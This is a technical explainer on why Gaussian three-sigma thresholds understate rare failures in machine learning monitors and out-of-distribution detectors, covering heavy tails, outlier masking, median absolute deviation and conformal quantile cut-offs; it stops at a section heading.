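# Tail risk and out-of-distribution inputs in machine learning: why Gaussian-style thresholds understate rare failures

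## What a three-sigma threshold claims, and the six premises behind it

Tail risk is the risk of rare, extreme outcomes at the edges of a distribution. In finance, the phrase usually refers to price moves of more than three standard deviations. A machine learning system faces the same problem whenever it has to decide, without human review, whether an input or a prediction is safe to act on. Usually, the system applies a cut-off to a score. It raises an alarm or hands over to a person if the score lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, or if the model's own confidence falls below 99%, and otherwise carries on.

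Engineers set the cut-off using data they already have. The distribution of inputs or scores in that data is the reference distribution. A later input may be extreme but still come from the reference distribution, or it may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution, such as a scan from a hospital whose machines aren't in the training data.

### The normal curve and the z-score

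The mean, written μ, is the average of a set of values. The standard deviation, σ, measures their spread: take each value's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares, and take the square root. Dividing a value's distance from the mean by σ gives its z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 3 therefore means "three standard deviations above the mean", whatever the units.

The normal, or Gaussian, curve is the symmetrical bell shape whose height at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Because z is squared, the height falls by a larger factor with each step away from the center, by 12 between z = 2 and z = 3 and by 33 between z = 3 and z = 4. The tail, the part of the distribution beyond some high value, therefore contains very little of the probability.

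| Distance from the mean | Share within, both sides | Share beyond, both sides | Share beyond, upper side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 68.3% | 31.7% (1 in 3) | 15.9% (1 in 6) |
| 2σ | 95.4% | 4.6% (1 in 22) | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
| 3σ | 99.73% | 0.27% (1 in 370) | 0.135% (1 in 741) |
| 5σ | 99.99994% | 0.00006% (1 in 1.7 million) | 0.00003% (1 in 3.5 million) |

Most monitors flag only high scores, so the last column applies to them. Quantiles give the same information in reverse, from probability to threshold. The 95% quantile is the value that 95% of the distribution lies below, and for a normal distribution it is 1.645σ above the mean.

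A sigma threshold is a cut-off at a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean, paired with a false-alarm rate taken from the normal curve. Without that rate, "three sigma" is only a convention for where to draw a line, which is how factory quality control has long used it. A control chart plots measurements from a production line between two limits, and a point outside them prompts a search for a cause. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the normal-curve probabilities as 0.00135 for one side and 0.0027 for both, and calls the standard of about two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number". According to NIST, American practice accepts three-sigma limits whether or not the measurement follows a normal curve, while British statisticians generally prefer to fix the probability and work back to the limit. The two methods give different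 limits when the data are skewed. For a count that averages 0.8 and follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent random events), the upper three-sigma limit is 3.48, and chance alone produces a count above it 0.9% of the time, nearly seven times the one-sided normal-curve rate.

The rule is also used well outside factories. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies it to power-grid measurements and flags any reading whose z-score reaches 3 in either direction. *ZClip* (2025) uses z-scores to catch sudden spikes in the gradient norm, which is roughly the size of the correction a language model receives at each training step. The exact false-alarm rate hardly matters for catching spikes, but it does matter in *SLAM* (2026), a method for detecting a hidden watermark in machine-written text. The detector flags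 text at z ≥ 2.0, and the quoted false-positive rate of about 2.3% comes from a Gaussian fit to the scores of unmarked text.

Even on normal data, the rate in the table applies to a single comparison. *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025) explicitly assumes normality and applies the three-sigma rule to each measured feature separately, deleting the whole row if any feature crosses the threshold. With ten independent normal features, an ordinary row would have a 2.7% chance of deletion, about ten times the rate for a single feature.

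### One monitor, from score to alarm

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built a simple monitor. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes, so text with typos was unfamiliar to it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a short list of active features, to give each text an "energy score". The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs that activity badly or needs many features, or rarely used ones, to describe it.

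Clean text had a mean score of 527.9, which rose to 568.7 when half of the words contained typos. A detector computes the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the training texts, converts each new score to a z-score, and flags the text if z exceeds the cut-off. If σ were 12, a three-sigma cut-off would be 527.9 + 3 × 12 = 563.9, and a text that scored 568.7 would have a z-score of 3.4 and be flagged.

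Such a monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of familiar or safe inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of unfamiliar or unsafe inputs that it lets through. Suresh and colleagues tried six cut-offs on texts with typos in 80% of the words. The results appear below, beside the normal curve's predictions.

| Cut-off | False-alarm rate, normal curve | False-alarm rate, observed | Miss rate, observed |
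|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 0.5σ | 30.9% | 29.7% | 0% |
| μ + 1σ | 15.9% | 14.8% | 0% |
| μ + 1.5σ | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| μ + 2σ | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| μ + 2.5σ | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| μ + 3σ | 0.135% | 0.2% | 11.4% |

Up to two sigma, the normal curve predicts the false-alarm rate to within about a percentage point, and beyond that the observed rate is only a little higher than predicted. The fit is probably this good partly because each text's score is an average over the text, and averages of many small contributions tend towards a normal distribution. Two sigma was also the best overall cut-off on this test, since three sigma gave slightly fewer false alarms but many more misses.

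The miss rate depends on how far unfamiliar inputs push the score, so it can't be determined from clean text alone. A corrupted text outscored a clean one 99.9% of the time when 80% of the words had typos, but only 81.5% of the time when 20% did, so the same three-sigma threshold would miss far more of the lightly corrupted texts. The choice of score matters just as much. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores for monitoring a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, both at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. The monitor caught over 90% of the wrong solutions when it used a score from a separate model that grades reasoning steps, and about half when it used the generating model's own word probabilities.

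Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are real, because that also depends on how common failures are. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for silent failures, runs in which an AI agent falls short of its task but reports no error. They measured each step's distance from normal in standard deviations, but set the cut-off from data rather than the normal curve, at the score that 10% of known good runs exceed. If one run in a hundred fails and the monitor catches every failure, it raises 100 true alarms and 990 false ones in 10,000 runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

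Papers on OOD detectors, which score how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm past a cut-off, seldom use the plain names for these rates. They usually report "FPR at 95% TPR", the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. "Positive" normally means *familiar* here, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector wrongly accepts. The figure is therefore a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that get through when the cut-off flags 5% of familiar ones. Both *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define it this way. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the same label for the reverse quantity, the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so each paper's definition is worth checking.

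*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors relying on an image classifier's output scores missed, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images when set to flag 5% of familiar ones. A three-sigma threshold allows far fewer false alarms, so it misses more. In a toy case from the same paper, familiar values follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. A cut-off at 1.645 flags 5% of the familiar values and misses 36% of the unfamiliar ones. Raising the cut-off to 3 reduces false alarms to 0.135% but increases misses to 84%.

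### Rare, new and wrong

Engineers often use one cut-off to decide whether a value is rare, whether the input comes from outside the training distribution, and whether the model is wrong about that input. A z-score is direct evidence only about rarity.

A rare value can come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. A normal distribution puts one reading in 741 above three sigma even when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish outlier detection, which looks for points that differ markedly from the rest of the data, from OOD detection, which looks for points from another distribution.

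New inputs need not look rare. Li and colleagues describe a classifier trained only on cats and dogs and then shown an airplane. If the airplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently. They tested a similar case by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. A standard distance score ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the trained classes 53.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The network's training did not require it to learn what separates dogs from cats.

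A classifier can also be right about an input that is new to it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier on artificially brightened photographs. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier still got 80.4% right, down about 13 points, and at a factor of 4 it got 37.9% right. A detector that rejected every image brightened by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. The same classifier got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, so errors also occur on familiar inputs.

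Guérin and colleagues also measured what share of a model's errors an ideal OOD detector would catch. They used the known labels to simulate a detector that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Even in the most favourable tests, where every unfamiliar image belonged to a class the model had no label for, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images. A stream with fewer unfamiliar images would leave a larger share of the errors undetected.

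### The argument in six premises

If the scores have a normal tail, the cut-off is well estimated and the source of inputs is stable, we can establish a false-alarm rate. To conclude that the system is safe to run, we also need a link between extreme scores and failures, and a judgement about how much harm the remaining failures do. The full argument has six premises.

1. **The score's tail falls off like a normal curve's.** The figure of 0.135% at three sigma depends on this. A score can look bell-shaped in the middle and still have a heavy tail, for instance one that follows a power law, in which extreme values are far more common.

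2. **The cut-off is well estimated from the sample.** In practice μ and σ are estimates. Naagarajan and Streif had 64 good runs to calibrate their main test, and a one-in-741 event will most likely not turn up even once in 64 runs. An engineer who wants a rate that low has to extrapolate, and the normal curve is the easiest way to do it.

3. **An extreme score marks the inputs on which the model fails.** Guérin and colleagues describe the reasoning behind OOD detection in these terms: networks should do well on data like their training data and badly on other data. If so, a monitor can track strangeness, which needs no labels, as a stand-in for error.

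4. **Future inputs come from the reference distribution.** Suresh and colleagues note that most machine learning theory and practice rests on this assumption and that it rarely holds outside controlled research. The statistical guarantees that Schirmer and colleagues give for their monitor need it too. Taken strictly, it would leave an OOD detector with nothing to detect, so the premise has to mean that the *familiar* inputs keep their distribution while strangers occasionally join them.

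5. **How often scores cross the line matters, and how large the loss is does not.** A reading at 3.1σ and a reading at 30σ set off the same alarm. False-alarm and miss rates likewise count every error as one, whether it costs a minute or a life.

6. **The remaining failure rate is negligible for the number of uses.** Suppose a designer treats anything above three sigma as too rare to plan for. A machine that takes one reading a day will cross that line about once in two years. A service that handles a million requests a day will cross it about 1,350 times a day, even if the tail is perfectly normal.

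## Heavy tails: how far the normal curve understates extreme values

The first premise is that a score's tail falls off like a normal curve's, which is unusually steep. The logarithm of the normal curve's height drops with the square of the distance from the mean, so going from 3σ to 6σ quadruples the drop, and the chance of a higher value shrinks from 1 in 741 to 1 in a billion. In an exponential tail, the logarithm drops in proportion to the distance. In a power-law tail, it drops only in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, so each doubling of the distance divides the probability by the same factor, such as 8.

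Because the normal curve falls so steeply, a very large total almost always comes from several moderately unusual values rather than a single extreme one. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, compares two routes to the same total: two independent 3σ events have a joint probability of 1.8 in a million, while a single 6σ event has a probability of 1 in a billion. Heights behave like this, so if two strangers' heights add up to 4.1 metres, both are probably about 2.05 metres tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own $36 million between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

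### Light, heavy, subexponential and power-law tails

Formally, a variable X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive number s, however small, and light-tailed otherwise (*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, 2015). The exponential gives enormous weight to large values of X, so the average is finite only if large values become rare fast enough. Two narrower classes describe most of the heavy tails found in practice.

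| Tail | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The average of e^(sX) is finite for some s > 0 | Normal, exponential, any score with an upper limit |
| Heavy | The average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0 | Everything in the two rows below |
| Subexponential | P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows | Lognormal (a variable whose logarithm is normal) |
| Power-law | P(X > x) = L(x) · x^(−α) | Pareto, Student-t |

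In the subexponential row, X₁ and X₂ are independent positive copies of X. The limit of 2 means that, for large x, the sum is about twice as likely to exceed x as X alone, because a large sum usually comes from one large term and either term can be the large one. Mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump, and the wealth example illustrates it. In the last row, L(x) is a "slowly varying" function, which means that doubling a large x hardly changes it. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. α is the reciprocal of the shape parameter γ used in extreme value theory, so α = 3 corresponds to γ = 1/3. Every power-law tail is subexponential, and every subexponential tail is heavy.

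A power-law variable has a finite variance only if α is above 2. At or below 2, it has no finite σ, so a three-sigma threshold is undefined. An engineer can still compute a standard deviation from a sample, but it will keep jumping upwards as new extremes arrive.

"Fat-tailed" has no settled meaning. Many authors use it only for power laws. Taleb sometimes uses it for power laws and other very thick tails, and sometimes for any distribution with a higher kurtosis (the average fourth power of the z-score) than the normal curve's 3. A distribution can be fat-tailed by kurtosis but not heavy-tailed by the exact definition, or the reverse, because kurtosis depends on the whole distribution and the exact definition depends only on the tail's limit at very large values.

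A light tail isn't necessarily a normal one. An exponential variable, which has a light tail, exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations 1.8% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as a normal variable does. Ruling out a heavy tail is therefore not enough to establish the first premise.

### A worked example: Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom

The Student-t distributions are symmetrical and bell-shaped, like the normal curve, but have power-law tails. A number called the degrees of freedom, ν, equals the tail exponent α. At ν = 1 the distribution is the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and as ν grows the curve approaches the normal. At ν = 3 the standard deviation is √3, and dividing by √3 gives a variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which we can compare directly with a standard normal one. The chance that it exceeds k standard deviations is

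P(X > k) = [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)] / π

| Threshold | Normal curve | Student-t, ν = 3 | Student-t ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2.28% (1 in 44) | 2.03% (1 in 49) | 0.89 |
| 3σ | 0.135% (1 in 741) | 0.69% (1 in 144) | 5.1 |
| 5σ | 0.00003% (1 in 3.5 million) | 0.16% (1 in 617) | 5,650 |
| 10σ | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.021% (1 in 4,770) | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The error grows as events become rarer. For large k the formula is close to 2/(3πk³), so doubling k divides the probability by about 8, while the normal probability falls much faster. For a service that handles a million requests a day, a three-sigma monitor on this score would raise about 6,900 false alarms a day instead of the 1,350 expected under the normal curve. Moving the cut-off to five sigmas would still leave about 1,600 a day, compared with one every three or four days under the normal curve.

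A check at two sigmas would not have revealed any of this. In a sample of 1,000 readings, about 23 normal scores or 20 Student-t scores would exceed 2σ, a difference well within chance. The two tails cross near 2.1σ because both variables have the same standard deviation. The Student-t's rare extreme values add a lot to its variance, so its ordinary values must lie closer to the mean. About 82% of Student-t values are within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for the normal curve.

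A check at one sigma is more informative here, since 9% of the Student-t values lie above it, compared with 16% of the normal ones. The typo monitor in the first section passed such a check, with 14.8% of clean texts above one sigma, so its scores clearly do not follow this Student-t curve. But a good match in the center doesn't show how often scores exceed five sigmas. Suppose 999 readings in 1,000 come from one normal curve and the other comes from a curve ten times as wide. Then 14.8% of readings also lie above one sigma, but about 0.03% lie above five, roughly a thousand times the normal rate.

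Taleb points out that a large deviation is evidence about which distribution produced it. Suppose an engineer is 99.99% sure that a score is normal and considers the Student-t above the only alternative. A reading above 6σ is about 960,000 times more probable under the Student-t, so observing one moves the odds to about 96 to 1 in the Student-t's favor. By the same reasoning, the trading losses of 2007 that bankers described as 25-sigma events are better explained by a wrong choice of curve than by bad luck.

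### How ordinary variation produces heavy tails

Heavy tails can arise simply from pooling groups of data that are each normal but differ in spread. Suppose a sensor's readings have a constant mean, with a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of readings and 3 for the other 10%, perhaps because a nearby machine is running. The pooled standard deviation is 1.34. About 2.2% of readings fall more than two pooled standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the normal figure. Beyond three, the share is 0.9%, nearly 7 times the normal figure, and beyond five it is about 4,400 times the normal figure.

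Almost all of the extreme readings come from the noisy tenth. The quiet readings pull the pooled σ down, so a line at five pooled sigmas is only 2.2 standard deviations out for the noisy readings. An engineer who knows when the machine is running can divide each reading by the standard deviation for its own condition, and the normal curve then holds.

This mixture is still light-tailed by the exact definition, because its far tail falls like that of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3. The form of the tail depends on how the spread varies, and Taleb works out several cases. The pooled tail is roughly exponential if the variance follows a gamma distribution, a common skewed curve for positive quantities, and it is a power law if the *inverse* of the variance does.

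*Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (Hanson, 2007) uses the second case to model a researcher's uncertainty about the error bar on a measurement. The true standard deviation is σ₀/√ω, where σ₀ is the stated error and ω follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/a. When ω is near zero, the true standard deviation is far larger than the stated error. Averaging the normal curve over ω gives a Student-t distribution with ν = 2a. The worked example above has a = 1.5, so we can read it as a normal variable whose spread is uncertain.

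### What a standard deviation guarantees by itself

Two classical inequalities limit the share of extreme values for a distribution of any shape, provided its mean and standard deviation are known and finite. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of values at least k standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides, to 1/k². Cantelli's inequality limits the share on one side to 1/(1 + k²). At three standard deviations, these limits are 11% and 10%, compared with 0.27% and 0.135% under the normal curve.

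The limits are loose because they have to cover every possible distribution, including very artificial ones. For example, a variable that takes the value 3 one time in ten and −1/3 the rest of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It reaches three sigmas exactly 10% of the time, which is Cantelli's limit, so no one can tighten that limit without assuming more about the data.

A cut-off based on this guarantee would be useless for most monitors. An engineer would have to set it at 27σ to bring Cantelli's limit down to 0.135%. The same rate requires a cut-off of only 5.3σ for the Student-t score and 3σ for a normal score. If unfamiliar inputs score two standard deviations above familiar ones, as in the toy case in the first section, a cut-off at 27σ would miss practically all of them.

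### How often real measurements disagree by five sigmas

For the largest test of the normal curve against real error bars, the physicist David Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times (*Not Normal*, 2017). The measurements came from medical trials, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons in which several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or the carbon-14 in an archaeological sample.

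Bailey took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by the combined stated uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 108 ± 4, the difference is 8 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so z, their ratio, is 1.6. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors normal, z would exceed 5 in about 6 of every 10 million comparisons.

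| Field | Measurements | Fitted ν | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 1.6 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 2.0 | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 2.8 | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 5,580 | 3.3 | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| *Normal curve* | | *∞* | *4.6%* | *0.27%* | *0.00006%* |

Student-t curves fitted the differences far better than any other family Bailey tried. The fitted values of ν were close to the 3 in the worked example, and some were lower. Five-sigma disagreements were about 35,000 times as common in medicine as the normal curve predicts, and about 200,000 times as common in the laboratory comparisons.

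Researchers understate their errors, which explains part of the gap and why even the two-sigma column is too high. But understatement alone would only widen the normal curve, and a wider normal curve doesn't fit the data. Widening it by about half would put 18% of the medical differences above 2, matching what Bailey found, but only 0.08% above 5, where Bailey found 2.0%.

Bailey also considered whether publication bias or old, sloppy work could explain the heavy tails. Journals would have to reject millions of studies for selective publication to produce one false five-sigma result from normal errors. Old, sloppy work is an unlikely explanation because the newest data, the laboratory comparisons, have the heaviest tail. When someone found the cause of an extreme disagreement, it was often a mistake the error analysis didn't cover. In 1996, Germany's national metrology institute reported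 a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50σ from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component.

The lightest tail, with a ν of about 10, came from measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories, which compare methods regularly. Bailey takes this as roughly the best that careful people achieve, but it still implies five-sigma outliers about a thousand times as often as the normal curve does. The same laboratories' chemical analyses had a heavier tail, with a ν of about 2.

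Smaller studies also found more extreme values than a normal curve predicts. *Hubble tensions* (2022) examined 163 measurements of the universe's expansion rate and found 11.7% of them more than three stated errors from the weighted average, against an expected 0.27%. Hanson analyzed 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles and found that the data favored a Student-t over a normal curve by about 55,000 to 1, with a best-fitting ν of 2.6. Without the most discrepant measurement, 9.5σ out, the odds fell to 42 to 1. These odds still favor the Student-t, but most of the apparent strength of the evidence came from one data point, which is typical of evidence about tails.

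Bailey's pairs are not independent. Ten measurements of one quantity make 45 pairs, and one bad measurement affects nine of them. Bailey weighted the pairs so that each measurement counted equally, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole quantities instead of pairs. Separate laboratories may also share methods and expectations. That would usually make their results agree too well, so the true tails may be heavier than the measured ones. It is less likely that their errors were negatively correlated, and even if the correlation were perfect, correcting for it would shrink z by at most a factor of √2.

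A more important limit here is that the study tests *reported* uncertainties, which depend partly on the researchers' judgement. An engineer who computes σ from thousands of past scores avoids some of those errors of judgement, so Bailey's rates do not predict those of any particular monitor. But they do show that a stated σ and a normal curve predict extremes poorly, even when experts have strong reasons to get the error bar right. Particle physicists in effect allow for this with their convention of claiming a discovery only at five sigmas. By Bailey's figures, a five-sigma disagreement in their field happens about 1 time in 40, which is far more often than a normal curve predicts but still rare enough for the rule to be useful.

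### When the normal curve is a good model

The case for the normal curve rests on the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent values from the same distribution approaches a normal curve, whatever the distribution's shape, as long as its variance is finite. This often happens quickly. Taleb plots sums of uniform variables, which are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, and the sum of three already forms a recognizable bell. Many monitoring scores, including the typo monitor's, are averages of this kind, taken over the words of a text or the pixels of an image.

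The case is stronger still if each term has fixed limits. For an average of n independent terms between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of exceeding its expected value by t or more at exp(−2nt²). The exponent contains the square of the distance, as in the normal curve, and the bound holds all the way into the tail. A designer can create this situation by capping each term before averaging, but the average then ignores how extreme a capped term was.

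Bounding a score's range does little to make Gaussian thresholds accurate unless many scores are averaged. A score that is 1 for one input in 100 and 0 for the rest can't have a heavy tail, since it never exceeds 1. But its standard deviation is about 0.1, so one input in 100 lies almost ten standard deviations above the mean. Confidence scores that cluster near one end of their range can behave similarly.

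When the terms are unbounded, their average approaches the normal curve first in the center and much later in the tail. The textbook *Theory of Financial Risk* stresses that the central limit theorem justifies the normal curve only for the central part of a sum, whose width depends on the number of terms. For sums of n power-law terms with finite variance, Taleb gives this width as roughly √(n log n) on each side. If each term has a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √n, so the normal curve holds out to about √(log n) sigmas. That is 2.1 sigmas for 100 terms, 3.0 for 10,000 and 3.7 for a million.

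Beyond that zone, extreme sums come mainly from a single big jump. *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables* (2025) describes how one large term carries the sum over a high level and the remaining terms leave it roughly there. A sum of n terms is therefore about n times as likely to cross that level as a single term is. In the Student-t example, averaging n readings thus divides the five-sigma tail probability by only about √n. With 100 readings, five-sigma averages are still about 600 times as common as the normal curve predicts, and with 10,000 they are about 60 times as common. Matching the normal curve at five sigmas would take tens of millions of readings.

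An engineer can check the data for this problem. *Refining the Central Limit Theorem Approximation via Extreme Value Theory* (2018) notes that the normal approximation is poor when the largest single term, measured in standard deviations, is not much smaller than √n. Among 100 of the Student-t readings, the largest is typically around 3.5 in size and √n is 10, so one reading can shift the sum by a third of the sum's standard deviation. The paper models the few largest terms separately with extreme value theory and keeps the normal curve for the rest.

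The theorem's other condition, independence, is harder to meet. Neighboring words in a text and neighboring pixels in an image resemble each other, so an average over 1,000 words may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent terms. A shared cause, such as a miscalibrated camera, can shift every term in the same direction, and averaging within one image will not cancel the shift.

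## Setting a threshold from data: standard deviations, quantiles and extreme value theory

The second premise is that the cut-off is well estimated. With 64 past scores, as in Naagarajan and Streif's main test, an estimate of μ + 3σ is typically off by about 0.3σ in either direction, even if the scores are perfectly normal. The false-alarm rate is 0.35% for a cut-off at μ + 2.7σ and 0.05% for one at μ + 3.3σ, so two equally good samples could give rates that differ by a factor of seven. Reducing the typical error to 0.1σ takes about 550 scores.

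Those figures assume normally distributed data with no errors. With heavy tails or a few bad readings, the choice of method matters more than the sample size. Engineers mostly choose among the sample standard deviation, a more robust version based on the median, a quantile read directly from the data, and a curve fitted to the tail alone.

### How outliers inflate the standard deviation

UMass' *Q Test* (2019), a laboratory handout, lists eight readings: 25.1, 21.2, 27.5, 22.7, 23.8, 26.3, 40.6 and 22.9. Without the 40.6, the mean is 24.2 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so 40.6 is more than seven standard deviations above the mean. Including 40.6 in the calculation raises the mean to 26.3 and the standard deviation to 6.1. The three-sigma cut-off is then 44.7, which doesn't flag 40.6 because its z-score is now 2.3.

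No single reading among eight could have crossed that line, however large it was. Ronald Shiffler showed in 1988 that the largest z-score in a sample of n cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n. To see where the limit comes from, suppose that n − 1 readings equal 0 and one equals M. The mean is M/n and the sample standard deviation is M/√n, so the z-score of the odd reading is

z = (M − M/n) / (M/√n) = (n − 1)/√n

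M cancels, because making the outlier larger increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. With 10 readings the limit is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule never raises an alarm on any of them. It takes at least 11 readings for a z-score to exceed 3, and at least 27 for one to exceed 5. (These figures use the usual sample formula, which divides the sum of squares by n − 1. Dividing by n instead gives a limit of √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for 10 readings.)

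The limit on z-scores applies only when the score being tested is part of the sample that sets the cut-off. If a monitor computes its cut-off once and then tests new scores, their z-scores can be any size, but an outlier in the original sample still raises the cut-off for all of them.

Several outliers together are harder to find than one. If k of the n readings share the same extreme value, each has a z-score of at most √((n − k)(n − 1)/(kn)). Among 20 readings, a lone outlier can reach 4.25, but two equal outliers can each reach only 2.92. In larger samples, this maximum depends almost entirely on the share of outliers, and once that share is a tenth, none of them can exceed 3. This is the same 10% limit that Cantelli's inequality gives, so collecting more data with the same share of bad readings does not help.

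Statisticians call the effect masking. GraphPad's *The problem of masking* demonstrates it with two data sets that differ in a single point. Grubbs' test, which compares the largest z-score with a critical value, finds the outlier in the set that has one but finds none in the set that clearly has two. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* therefore recommends the test only for a single outlier in roughly normal data. For several outliers, one option NIST describes is to remove the most extreme reading, recompute the mean and standard deviation, and repeat up to a chosen number of times, with a separate critical value at each step. Removing extreme readings can reveal outliers that they masked.

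However, deleting every reading beyond three standard deviations will remove some good data. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, point out that a single normal reading has a 0.135% chance of being at least three standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 40 has a 5.3% chance and the largest of 100 a 12.6% chance. The deletion lowers the standard deviation by about 1% on normal data, but by 22% on the Student-t data with ν = 3 from the previous section, where it also removes the readings that carried the information about the tail.

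Deleting outliers can also leave most of the bad data in place. In a made-up example from the same booklet, a wrong instrument setting spoils 4 of 20 measurements. One of them, 17.64, stands out among values near 7.5, but the other three look ordinary.

### The median and the median absolute deviation

The median is the middle value of the sorted data. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the readings' distances from that value. For the eight laboratory readings, the median is 24.45 and the MAD is 1.8.

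Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745σ of its center, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, estimates σ. Here the estimate is 2.7, which puts a cut-off three estimated standard deviations above the median at 32.5, so the rule flags 40.6. Hause Tutorials' *Use median absolute deviation instead of z-score to detect outliers* (2019) works through a more extreme case, in which one of nine scores is 994 away from the median. That score has a robust z-score of about 168, although its ordinary z-score could not exceed 2.67, by Shiffler's limit.

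The median absolute deviation (MAD) resists outliers because moving one reading further out doesn't change which value is in the middle. According to a tutorial by Baeldung, a programming site, a single outlier can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large, while the median tolerates outliers in up to half of the data. On clean normal data, the MAD is noisier than the standard deviation and needs about 2.7 times as many readings for the same precision. The MAD fails when more than half of the scores are identical, as they can be for a classifier that usually outputs a confidence of 1. It is then zero, so any other score is infinitely many MADs from the median.

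The factor of 1.4826 used to scale the MAD is derived from the normal distribution, and so is any false-alarm rate calculated for the resulting cut-off. On heavy-tailed data, this cut-off can produce more false alarms than one based on the standard deviation. Values from a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 are packed closely around the center, so the scaled MAD is only 0.65 of the true standard deviation. A cut-off at three scaled MADs therefore lies at 1.96 true standard deviations, and 2.1% of scores exceed it, three times as many as exceed the ordinary three-sigma line.

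The MAD is the better choice if the extreme values in the reference data are mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a sensor that was briefly unplugged. If they are real readings of a kind the system will receive in use, ignoring them makes the cut-off too low. It is often impossible to tell which they are from the numbers alone, so someone has to find out how the readings arose.

### Quantiles and the conformal guarantee

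An engineer can avoid assuming a particular distribution by sorting the reference scores and taking the cut-off from the sorted list. With 10,000 scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the cut-off goes just below the 100th highest score.

Conformal prediction adds an exact guarantee to this. Suppose that n calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the engineer sorts the calibration scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

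k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

as the cut-off. With 99 calibration scores and α = 1%, k is 99, so the cut-off is the highest score seen. A new score beats all 99 only if it ranks first among 100, which happens one time in a hundred. The argument uses neither a mean nor a variance, so it holds for the heaviest tails as well as for normal ones.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so the true false-alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. With 99 scores, it exceeds 2% for about 14% of calibration sets and 3% for about 5%. With 999 scores, it typically stays within 0.3 percentage points of 1%.

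The larger limitation is that no finite cut-off can guarantee a rate α below 1/(n + 1), because the formula then calls for position n + 1 in a list of n scores. With 64 calibration runs, the lowest rate an engineer can guarantee is 1 in 65, or 1.5%. Matching the three-sigma rate of 0.135% takes 740 scores, and a rate of one in a million takes 999,999. Estimates become unreliable well before α falls to this limit, since the values of the highest few scores depend mostly on chance. *Bounded AUKS* (2026), a paper on evaluating anomaly detectors, gives this instability as its reason for fitting a curve to the upper tail.

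Exchangeability is also a strong condition. It fails if the inputs drift so that later scores tend to be higher than earlier ones, or if the calibration scores come from the model's own training data, which the model fits better than new data. It also usually fails for consecutive sensor readings, where one high value makes another more likely to follow.

### DetectViT: a three-sigma rule compared with a percentile

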